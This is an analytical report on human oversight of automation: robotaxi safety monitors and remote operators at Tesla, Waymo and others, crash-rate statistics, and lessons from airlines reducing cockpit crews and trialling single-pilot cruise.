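Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and gave its first rides without one in January 2026. By August, Tesla seemed to have removed all monitors from the Austin service. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that a crowdsourced tracker recorded 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, none with a monitor aboard.

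The tracker covers only the rides that its contributors record, and its creator interned over the summer on Tesla's robotaxi team. But riders' posts on social media support the finding. Part of the apparent increase in driverless cars came from better data, because the tracker had been undercounting them.

Tesla's cars in Austin had 14 crashes between the launch and mid-January 2026, and monitors were aboard for almost all of that time. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, gives an estimate of 800,000 miles driven in the same period, or one crash every 57,000 miles. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% interval is one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

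Tesla says the average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. At that rate, a driver would have about 3.5 crashes in 800,000 miles. Tesla had four times as many, with an interval from 2.2 to 6.7 times. Gioino also cites a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles, which would make Tesla's rate almost nine times as high. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either difference, but the comparison also depends on the mileage and on what counts as a crash.

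The mileage combines about 700,000 paid miles through November with an estimate for the following weeks. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, attributes the resulting crash rate to the news site Electrek. If the cars also drove many miles without paying riders, the true rate is lower. To match Tesla's figure for the distance human drivers travel between crashes, the cars would have had to drive about 1.75 million miles, more than twice the estimated total.

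The definition of a crash could make a larger difference. Of the five crashes in December and January, two involved backing into objects at 1 or 2 mph, one was a collision with a truck at 4 mph, one involved a bus while the Tesla was stationary, and one was a collision with a fixed object at 17 mph while the Tesla was driving straight. Human drivers may never report a bump at 1 mph. If only a fifth of Tesla's 14 crashes would have counted in the human figures, its rate would be about one every 286,000 miles, slightly better than Tesla's figure for human drivers. Austin's streets may also differ from the roads covered by the national averages. David Zipper of MIT, quoted by Grzelewski, says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

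Tesla withholds the descriptions of its crashes as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor tried to intervene or whether another driver was at fault. Tesla initially reported only property damage from a crash in July 2025, then amended the report to say that someone had gone to the hospital.

On its second-quarter 2026 earnings call, Tesla claimed more than 380,000 robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents". This figure probably covers only driving without a monitor, since the service had already passed 700,000 miles the previous November. At the earlier crash rate, the cars would have crashed six or seven times over that distance. They may have improved, or Tesla, which has not defined "notable", may not be counting minor crashes. In August, a passenger filmed a car without a monitor driving through a line of plastic posts that had been there since at least February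 2024. A monitor might have prevented that collision, though nobody outside Tesla knows whether a remote operator approved the maneuver.

### Separating the driver from the system

A supervised car crashes when the system makes a dangerous error and the person fails to correct it. Ignoring crashes that other people cause, and assuming that every missed error leads to a crash:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses

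Very different combinations can produce the same record, as these invented examples show.

| Dangerous errors | Driver catches | Crashes with a driver | Crashes without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 98% | 1 per 50,000 miles | 1 per 1,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 80% | 1 per 50,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| 1 per 40,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 50,000 miles | 1 per 40,000 miles |

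Tesla's 14 crashes are consistent with any of these rows. The cars may have made many errors that alert monitors nearly always corrected, or few errors that inattentive monitors usually missed. A company deciding when to remove its drivers needs the last column, which it cannot work out from the crash record alone.

The table also shows that software can improve without lowering the crash rate under supervision. From the first row to the second, the system makes a tenth as many errors, but the driver misses 20% of them instead of 2%, so the crash rate stays the same. The vigilance research gives reason to expect drivers to miss a larger share of errors as the system improves, though the increase may not be this large.

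A company that counts necessary takeovers could estimate how often its system makes dangerous errors and what share of them the drivers catch. If drivers made 40 necessary takeovers and missed ten errors that led to crashes over the same distance, the system made 50 dangerous errors and the drivers caught 80% of them. Counting only the errors that led to crashes would understate how many the drivers missed, because many uncorrected errors do no harm.

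### Do trained drivers do better?

Safety drivers have advantages over the volunteers in most experiments. Companies choose them for their driving, train them and pay them to watch. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks, included practice with motorized dummies that stepped into the road, and ended with supervised work alongside a mentor. Baidu recruits former driving instructors and examiners. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a fatigue management program for the company's operators. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained operator at the wheel. That is far more experience than any simulator study can offer, but the mileage alone does not show how many errors those operators caught.

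Uber's record also looked good until the fatal crash. Over about 18 months, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two more, passersby vandalized stopped cars. The test car struck something in the other two, once when the operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Yet during much of that period, some of Uber's operators were using their phones and supervisors seldom checked, so a good crash record does not show that drivers are watching.

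Mackworth's radar observers were also motivated and extensively trained, but they still missed submarines, which went on to attack Allied ships. Safety drivers probably do best early in a program, when errors are common enough to keep them alert and their trust in the car is still low. They are likely to be least reliable near the end, when the company is preparing to remove them and most wants to know whether they are still needed.

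A company could directly measure how often safety drivers catch errors by introducing harmless ones at random times, such as a slight drift within the lane, and recording whether the driver responds. If drivers caught 45 out of 50, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 78% to 97%. These tests would also make errors more frequent, which should help drivers notice the real ones.

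## How well do remote operators perform?

After the safety driver leaves the car, remote staff can still make mistakes, and outsiders rarely see those mistakes. Robotaxi companies describe their procedures in detail but do not publish how often their remote staff are wrong. The other evidence is one well-documented wrong answer in Austin, five crashes during remote driving, and some small laboratory studies. In the most relevant study, people did best when they helped one car at a time and chose among paths the car suggested.

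### From request to answer at Waymo

In its letter to Markey of February 2026, Waymo described how a request goes from a car to an agent and back:

1. **Trigger.** The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may ask even when it could confidently proceed.
2. **Assignment.** Software matches the request with a free agent from a general pool who has passed a test for that type of question.
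3. **Review.** The agent examines the situation while the car continues to make its own decisions and usually resolves the question itself.
4. **Advice.** The agent answers the question or suggests a path.
5. **Decision.** The car follows the advice, delays it or rejects it. In a video that Waymo published in 2024, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Nobody watches a particular car between requests, so an agent usually starts without having seen what led up to the question.

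At May Mobility and Motional, agents mostly approve a plan that the car proposes or suggest another. Tesla's operators have wider powers. They can nudge a car a short distance forward or back, reboot its systems or change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it at up to 10 mph, which Tesla says avoids waiting for a first responder or field worker to move it. Baidu relies more heavily on remote driving. A remote driver's mistake can directly affect how the car moves, whereas a Waymo agent's mistake has an effect only if the car accepts the advice.

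### The Austin school bus

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

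There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent answered. That traffic may have misled the agent, but the NTSB has not said why the agent answered incorrectly.

The Austin case shows that Waymo's cars do not reject all unsafe advice. Waymo told Markey that it designs its system to refuse unsafe paths and tests this in every software release. This check can work well when the car has its own evidence, such as when its sensors detect a cyclist in the suggested path. In Austin, the car requested help because it could not confidently identify what its sensors had detected, so it had little basis for overruling the agent. The check is therefore likely to be weakest when the car most needs help.

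The car had also stopped correctly before it contacted the agent. If Waymo had programmed it to stay put until the bus moved or folded its stop arms, the wrong answer would have done no harm. A company could apply the same principle to other questions by letting an agent's answer make the car more cautious but not less. The drawback is that more cars would wait behind parked buses, and sometimes block traffic, when the agent was right that they could go.

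Waymo's software can also illegally pass a stopped school bus without bad advice from a remote agent. In December 2025, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update the software involved. It said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then proceeding, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Austin's school district had reported five incidents in November, after an earlier update meant to fix the problem. A remote agent could have been a useful second check on that software, but on January 12 the agent overrode the software's correct decision to stop.

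### The Markey investigation

On February 3, 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His staff followed up with the companies and published a report based on their answers. No company disclosed how often its remote operators intervene.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote operators overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driver's license, not an American one. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's staff disputed this, citing the Austin case. The staff also found no federal standard for remote assistance and wide differences in latency, the time a message takes to cross the network.

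| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | License required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | US |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | US |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 back | Not listed | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not listed | US |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | US, held for at least three years |
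| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | Not listed | US or Philippine |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 milliseconds | US |

The companies' training programs are more alike, with most combining lessons and simulations with supervised practice. According to Waymo's letter, its agents must pass a separate test for each type of request and recertify every six months, and they lose their certification immediately after a mistake. May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into training simulations and dismisses agents who keep making serious errors.

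Waymo's agents can log out whenever they feel tired, and its software gives their work to someone else. Shifts last up to 12 hours, but none of the companies told Markey whether operators make more mistakes late in a shift.

Markey also asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had no such crashes or near misses. Five weeks after the Austin case, Waymo withheld its answer as confidential. Tesla left the question out of its reply in late March, although two of its cars had already crashed while remote operators were driving them. A company's failure to report mistakes is therefore poor evidence that its operators don't make them.

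### Latency

Markey's office argues that Waymo's overseas agents add risk because messages take longer to reach them. The difference is a tenth of a second each way, so a question and its answer take about a fifth of a second longer, during which a car traveling at 25 mph covers about 7 feet. Responses take seconds on average, so most of the delay must be the time the agent takes to answer. The car also remains responsible for avoiding collisions. The extra latency is therefore a weak objection to overseas remote assistance. It could not have caused the Austin error, because the agent was in Michigan and the car was stopped.

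Latency matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because it delays every correction of the steering or brakes. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No study has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. In road-vehicle tests over a 4G network, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured delays of about 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 100 milliseconds back. During those 400 milliseconds, a car travels about 6 feet at 10 mph and almost 18 feet at 30 mph, not counting the operator's reaction time.

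Average figures also hide the longest delays. Long and variable latency makes it nearly impossible to operate a vehicle effectively, according to the review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. May Mobility's worst case is at least three and a half times its typical figure, and three companies in the table have a published typical figure but no published worst case. Engineers can partly compensate for latency with a predictive display, which estimates where the vehicle is now instead of showing where it was when the camera recorded it. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, tested such a display with 29 participants at a delay of 150 milliseconds, which they consider typical of 4G and 5G networks. However, a display can predict the car's own movement more easily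 than the movement of a pedestrian who has just stepped off the curb.

### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, according to *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026). In Austin in July 2025, a car would not proceed, so the safety monitor aboard asked for help. The remote operator drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing an injury that did not require hospitalization, according to Electrek. In January 2026, another Austin monitor asked for help with navigation. According to Tesla's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph and scraped the front fender and a tire.

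The other three crashes happened between May and August 2026. In Houston, a car hit a tree stump. In Dallas, a car wedged between a parked SUV and a concrete mixer truck touched the SUV at 0.4 mph. In Austin, a car hit a dumpster at about 1 mph in an alley with a utility pole on the other side.

Lambert notes that every remote takeover in these reports ended in a collision. That would be true however good the operators were, because companies file the reports only after crashes. Five crashes would be a poor record for 100 takeovers but a much better one for 50,000, and Tesla has not published the number of takeovers.

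The blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, so remote operators were driving in about 12% of them. Tesla describes remote driving as a rare last resort. As a rough comparison, if it accounted for 1% of the distance driven, its crash rate per mile would be about 13 times that of the rest of the driving. Part of that difference would come from the places where operators take over, since an alley that has stopped the automated system is likely to be difficult for anyone.

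Motorhead found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Neither company lets its staff drive remotely, so that result is weak evidence of how well their operators perform. An operator's mistaken advice could contribute to a crash without any remote driving, and the Austin violation would not appear in a count of crashes.

Tesla's speed limit probably kept the damage small, and it is close to the limit suggested by Cummings and colleagues. They considered remote takeovers feasible below 10 mph or after a car had pulled over, but unsafe at high speed with only seconds to respond (cited in Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ROADS*). Even so, all five of Tesla's cars hit stationary objects, which a person in the driver's seat could probably have seen more easily.

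### Understanding an unfamiliar scene

*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment on how long people need to understand a traffic scene. Participants watched videos of traffic on a three-lane road and then tried to reproduce the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this successfully, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other cars' relative speeds. The review also cites studies in which drivers took about 8 seconds to notice developing hazards and about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over.

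These studies covered ordinary driving and takeovers from inside a vehicle, so they are only an approximate guide to remote work. Their tasks were also harder than many of the requests remote agents handle. An agent may need only a moment to see that an object in the road is an empty bag, but judging whether there is time to pull out in front of moving traffic takes longer. Waymo grades its agents on correctness and handling time. If supervisors put too much weight on speed, agents may answer before they understand the scene.

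### Helping several cars at once

Colley and colleagues had 23 participants guide simulated cars through highway roadworks, with one to four cars requesting help at the same time. Participants had two minutes in each trial to resolve all the requests. They used three methods: drawing a path with the mouse, placing individual points for the car to follow, and choosing among paths that the car suggested. The car handled speed and collision avoidance.

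| Requests at once | Workload (20-point scale) | Average deviation from the lane center, compared with one request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | — |
| 2 | 7.8 | 17% more |
| 3 | 8.9 | 34% more |
| 4 | 9.5 | 25% more |

When participants received more requests, they also missed more of them and left stopped cars waiting longer. When several cars needed help, participants gave more than a quarter of their visual attention to the panel showing a second car. The fan-out formula leaves out the effect of this divided attention, because it uses the same time for helping one car whether or not others are waiting.

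Choosing a suggested path worked best. It had the lowest workload score, at 6.1 compared with 8.0 for placing points and 9.7 for drawing, and it kept the cars closer to the lane center. With four requests, participants missed far more when drawing than when using the other methods. Participants could finish a request with three inputs when choosing a path, instead of at least seven points or ten drawn paths at the normal zoom level.

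These results favor letting agents approve a car's plan, as May Mobility and Motional do, and returning each agent to the pool after a request, as Waymo does. But choosing among the car's suggestions works only if the car can find a good path. If every suggestion is wrong, a hurried agent may pick the least bad one instead of rejecting them all.

The participants were 24 years old on average and had no experience of remote operation, so trained staff would probably miss fewer requests. But the task was easier than real work because there was no network latency, every request concerned similar roadworks, and participants knew that a request was coming. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* used 148 students to compare camera viewpoints, but none of the earlier studies it tabulates had more than 36 participants. Samples of 36 or fewer can show that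 one display is much harder to use than another, but not how often a trained operator makes a rare and dangerous mistake.

Better displays may help people who monitor vehicles continuously. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated their awareness of ground and aerial vehicles higher when they also received touch signals, such as vibration, and that their workload did not increase. However, people who feel better informed may still give wrong answers.

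### The case for the companies and the case against

The companies argue that remote tasks are short and the car stays in control, so an operator's mistake should rarely matter. Waymo also cites a 2025 audit in which the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed an industry guideline. Waymo's letter includes no measurement of how often agents answer correctly. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has procedures and follows them, but weaker evidence that those procedures prevent mistakes.

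Markey's office is right that the public can't check the companies' claims without the missing rates and a common standard. Its concern about overseas staff is harder to assess. Someone who has never driven in the United States may not know when the law requires traffic to stop for a school bus, although Waymo says it trains its Philippine agents in local road rules. The only agent publicly known to have made that mistake worked in Michigan, but one case isn't enough to show that agents in the Philippines are equally accurate.

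Three numbers would do most to settle the dispute:

mistaken maneuvers = answers given × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers the car accepts

If agents gave 36,000 answers a day, one in 1,000 was wrong, and the cars rejected 90% of the wrong ones, the fleet would make 3.6 mistaken maneuvers a day. If the cars rejected only half, it would make 18. These inputs are invented, but the companies could measure the real ones. Waymo already reviews samples of its agents' work and trains agents on recordings of real events. It could insert recordings with known answers into ordinary shifts, then run the agents' wrong answers through a simulator to see which the cars would accept.

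The same method could settle the argument about overseas agents. If agents in one country were wrong 1% of the time and those in the other 1.5%, Waymo would need to check about 7,700 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking them all at a minute each would take about 260 hours. Reviewers would have to compare the same types of request, because Waymo gives its most complex cases only to agents in the United States.

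## What happened when airlines reduced their flight crews?

Airlines began reducing cockpit crews in the 1940s, long before robotaxi companies started taking people out of vehicles less than a decade ago. The crew of a long flight fell from five people to two as airlines removed one job at a time. Accident rates fell over the same period, but the two remaining pilots often miss changes in what the automation is doing. A European study published in June 2025 concluded that nobody can yet show that having one pilot alone at cruising altitude is as safe as having two.

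### From five people to two

An airliner crossing an ocean in the late 1940s could need two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. The dates below are approximate and varied by airline and route.

| Job | Main work | What replaced it | When most of the jobs went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving messages, often in Morse code | Long-range voice radio that pilots could use themselves | Late 1940s to 1960s |
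| Navigator | Working out the aircraft's position, partly from the stars | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own motion | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Running the engines and the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems | Automatic controls, and screens that show a fault and the steps for dealing with it | Mid-1960s to 2000s |

The flight engineer's job took longest to disappear, mainly because airlines eliminated it by replacing old aircraft, which can fly for decades. Small two-pilot jets entered service in the mid-1960s, but the first two-pilot Boeing 747 didn't follow until 1989, and some older jets still carried engineers in the 2000s. A robotaxi company can change its staffing after a software update, so it has much less time to notice any harm before the change reaches the whole fleet.

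Rules and labor agreements also slowed the change. Until 1965, US rules required a flight engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. The regulator then replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload. The Boeing 737 was certified for two pilots in the late 1960s, but two airlines were still flying it with three people in the cockpit in 1981.

Airlines cut the flight crew on long flights by 60%, from five people to two. They still employ many more pilots than they did in the 1950s, because air travel has grown by far more than the 2.5 times needed to offset the cut.

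### The 1981 task force

The dispute over the third crew member reached a crisis with the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, a larger version of a jet that two pilots had flown since the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified it for a crew of two in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a US pilots' union, objected. President Reagan named a task force the following March, after an agreement with the union averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

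The three members had 120 days. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits with two-person and three-person crews, and had independent experts review the data. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes what each side argued. ALPA and the flight engineers' union wanted a third person to share the work when something unexpected happened, look out for other aircraft and help if a pilot collapsed. They said automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often added work. Most of them did not call two-person crews unsafe, and ALPA conceded that the third person might one day become unnecessary.

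Manufacturers, airlines and many other pilots answered that the automation was reliable and that a bored third person could distract the other two. They argued that if company radio calls and cabin problems were overloading pilots, airlines should keep those distractions out of the cockpit instead of adding someone to deal with them.

Both sides of the debate over crew size had statistics, but the results depended heavily on which events the analyst counted, as with Tesla's crashes in Austin. Boeing compared accidents, violations and near misses, and concluded that jets with two-person crews had the better record. R. K. Hinz of Western Airlines objected that Boeing had not followed the official causes when deciding which accidents to blame on the crew. Using those causes, Hinz found lower accident rates for three-person crews. ALPA analyzed voluntary incident reports and found that two-person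 crews reported more altitude and clearance errors. The FAA found the two groups equally safe.

The task force therefore compiled its own data without excluding any accidents. It concluded unanimously that the record of two-person crews was "at least as good as" that of three-person crews, and that a third person on the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It reached the same conclusion about the designs of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification.

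This evidence supports the finding, but less strongly than the task force's firm wording suggests. Aircraft with two-person crews made up about 24% of the US airline fleet in 1980 but flew 42% of its passenger departures, so each made, on average, about 2.3 times as many flights as an aircraft with a larger crew. Those flights were probably shorter. Because accidents cluster around takeoff and landing, short-haul crews look worse when accidents are counted per flight hour than when they are counted per departure, even if they fly as well as other crews.

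McLucas and colleagues report that US airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights in 1980. About 1.7 million of those flights had two-person crews. With no fatal accidents in that many flights, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about one fatal accident in 560,000 flights. For the other 2.3 million flights, the limit is about one in 770,000. One year without a fatal accident could not have shown which crew size was safer, so the task force also relied on longer records and on the manufacturer's workload tests for certification.

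The members noticed that pilots used to three-person crews doubted that two were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews saw no difference. Staff opinion, for or against, is therefore poor evidence about a crew size that people have never worked in.

The task force found that two pilots would be enough on a large aircraft if the airline provided relief crews on particularly long flights, such as those over eight hours. Four decades later, manufacturers proposed to reduce the need for those relief pilots.

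### What pilots miss

Removing the flight engineer left two pilots to watch more automation. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots looked at speed, altitude and other basic flight information far more than at the display showing the automation's mode, which determines what the system is trying to do, such as hold an altitude or climb to a new one. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the system changed modes by itself. Some looked at the display but did not understand what the change meant.

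*The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, an older simulator study, compared crews in the traditional DC-9-30 with crews in the MD-88, a more automated descendant of the jet in the 1981 dispute. It found that differences in performance were generally small, but those that existed favored the DC-9-30. Both aircraft had two pilots, so the study does not test crew size, but it weakens the assumption that more automation will make up for a missing person.

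The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 shows how a missed mode change can lead to an accident. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes the Boeing 777's approach to San Francisco on July 6, 2013. A captain who was new to the 777 was flying, an instructor was monitoring from the other front seat, and a relief pilot sat behind them. The aircraft was too high, and the captain selected a mode that made it start climbing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, where it no longer controlled airspeed.

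None of the three pilots noticed. The aircraft slowed from its target of 137 knots to about 103 while sinking below the correct path. The crew tried to abort the landing from below 100 feet, too late to avoid hitting the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB attributed the pilots' poor monitoring of airspeed to their expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

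A third pilot did not prevent this crash, because all three could make the same mistaken assumption about the throttle. Adding people helps most when they check different things or have different information.

### Flying by hand

Pilots also need the skill to take over when the automation fails. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand had lasted fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practiced.

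The sixteen pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires than with hand-flying itself. Without the usual displays, they made more mistakes in tracking their position, working out the next navigation step and recognizing instrument failures. Bainbridge had expected both manual and cognitive skills to fade. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a simulator session spent only on hand-flying would miss the weaker skills. Those cognitive skills also matter most for remote assistants, who rarely touch a control.

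This practice takes staff time. European airline pilots normally face a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator. Suppose a pilot works 200 days a year and spends six of them on recurrent training and checks. An airline that needs the equivalent of 1,000 full-time pilots must then employ about 1,031. If one instructor teaches two pilots at a time, it also needs about 15 full-time instructors. The extra pilots and instructors make up less than 5% of the workforce, although the airline must also rent or buy simulators.

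### The proposal for one pilot in cruise

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned research on two ways of flying with fewer than two pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are aboard, but one flies alone during part of the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one person flies from takeoff to landing. Aerospace research centers in the Netherlands and Germany led the work and focused on extended minimum-crew operations because manufacturers expected to introduce them sooner.

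Pilots already monitor the flight alone for short periods. Under European guidance, one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. These naps are meant for unexpected fatigue, but Hilditch (2020) found that pilots at one long-haul airline took them on 46% of 239 flights. The new proposal would make solo flying a planned part of the trip and extend it to about two and a half hours at a time.

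The saving would come from long flights that now need a third or fourth pilot so that the others can rest. Going from three pilots to two would let an airline employ many fewer pilots, because it needs several for each seat. Respondents to a survey in EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management* averaged 9,306 flight hours over 18.8 years, or about 500 hours a year. At that rate, an aircraft that flies 4,000 hours a year needs about eight pilots per seat, compared with 4.2 people for a remote desk staffed around the clock.

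But an airline saves a pilot only if regulators let two pilots work a longer duty period because one can rest during the flight. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found no indication that EU limits would change, so they expected no economic benefit. Under the present limits, an airline would pay for new equipment, procedures and training and still need the same number of pilots.

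### Workload in the Airbus A350

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in which nine crews flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. One pilot left the cockpit, and the other flew alone until trouble began. The absent pilots waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping. To represent sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, the procedure barred them from acting or helping with decisions for 15 minutes after they were called.

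In one scenario, a passenger became ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The pilots who had been flying alone rated their mental demand from 0 to 10.

| | Sick passenger | Double hydraulic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Median mental demand while in charge alone | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Median after the second pilot resumed work | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Returning pilots who acted before the 15 minutes were up | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

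Individual ratings varied widely. During the hydraulic failure, two of the lone pilots gave the maximum of 10 and two gave 0. The ratings also probably understate how hard it would be to work alone for the full 15 minutes, because of the early help from returning pilots.

A pilot flying alone set course for Lisbon without noticing that strong winds had closed the airport. The crew found the mistake when they reviewed the decision together, and they went to Faro instead. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because a second warning sounded. Two-pilot crews make mistakes like these too, and the experiment had no two-pilot flights for comparison, so it cannot show how much more often a lone pilot would make them.

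The rule against early help forced pilots to choose between deciding alone and waiting for the captain, who is responsible for the flight. Some chose a diversion airport alone, while others waited. During the hydraulic failure, one pilot continued toward Iceland until the captain could take part, which took the plane farther from British airports. Several pilots said that a fixed recovery period felt artificial and would not work in a real emergency.

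Lone pilots also hesitated to call for help. Four of the nine ended their colleague's rest after the first or second call about the sick passenger, but the other five waited until a doctor aboard asked for an immediate landing. Pilots who called their colleague earlier tended to have less work. First officers said they would be reluctant to wake a captain without a good reason. Pilots also worried that an airline might plan flights so tightly that if one rest period ended early, the crew could not legally reach the destination.

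### Sleep and fatigue in the Airbus A320

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a separate experiment in Braunschweig in which the resting pilot could sleep in the cockpit seat. The researchers had planned to test ten crews twice each but recruited only five, who flew once each. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep and started the simulated flight at 6 a.m.

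Two crews completed a planned 150-minute rest period and faced an engine fire 40 minutes later. For the other three, an airport closure ended the rest after 67 minutes, and the fire followed three minutes later. The resting pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had been awake for about four minutes by then.

| Average time from the start of the fire | After a full rest period (2 crews) | Just after waking (3 crews) |
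|---|---|---|
| Pushing the engine's fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Releasing the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Releasing the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Clearing the fire warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The urgent steps took almost the same time. Much of the gap in the last row, the time taken to clear the warning, comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and that step is not time-critical. But one of the three pilots who had just woken judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work. Five crews are too few to show that sleep inertia is harmless, especially since earlier research found that it can last up to 35 minutes.

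Fatigue in the pilot who stayed awake may be a bigger problem. Four of the five lone pilots reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They avoided moving around or calling the cabin so they wouldn't wake their colleague. One said that in an emergency, the exhausted pilot at the controls might be worse off than the one who had just woken. The early start and a ban on coffee and food made the test harsher than many real flights. Fischer and colleagues also had no crew that flew the same hours with both pilots awake, so they could not separate the effect of being alone from the effect of a short night's sleep.

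Even an alert pilot may need the toilet before the planned 150 minutes are up. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, according to Zon and Roelen. A pilot who could not wait would leave the controls to someone who might still be half asleep.

### Detecting an incapacitated pilot

Two pilots in a cockpit can each see whether the other is well. In a 1971 simulator study that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and a minute and a half on average. One proposed substitute for this monitoring is for cabin crew to look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot became ill at a random moment between visits, the average delay until the next visit would be seven and a half minutes, five times the average in the study. Cabin crew might also miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have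 no cabin crew.

Monitoring devices have different weaknesses. Cameras and eye trackers can detect drooping eyelids but may fail in poor light or when the pilot wears sunglasses. Software can look for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may make no inputs for a long time. Trains use a switch that the driver has to keep operating, but EASA cites a 2003 Australian rail accident in which the foot pedal stayed pressed after the driver was incapacitated.

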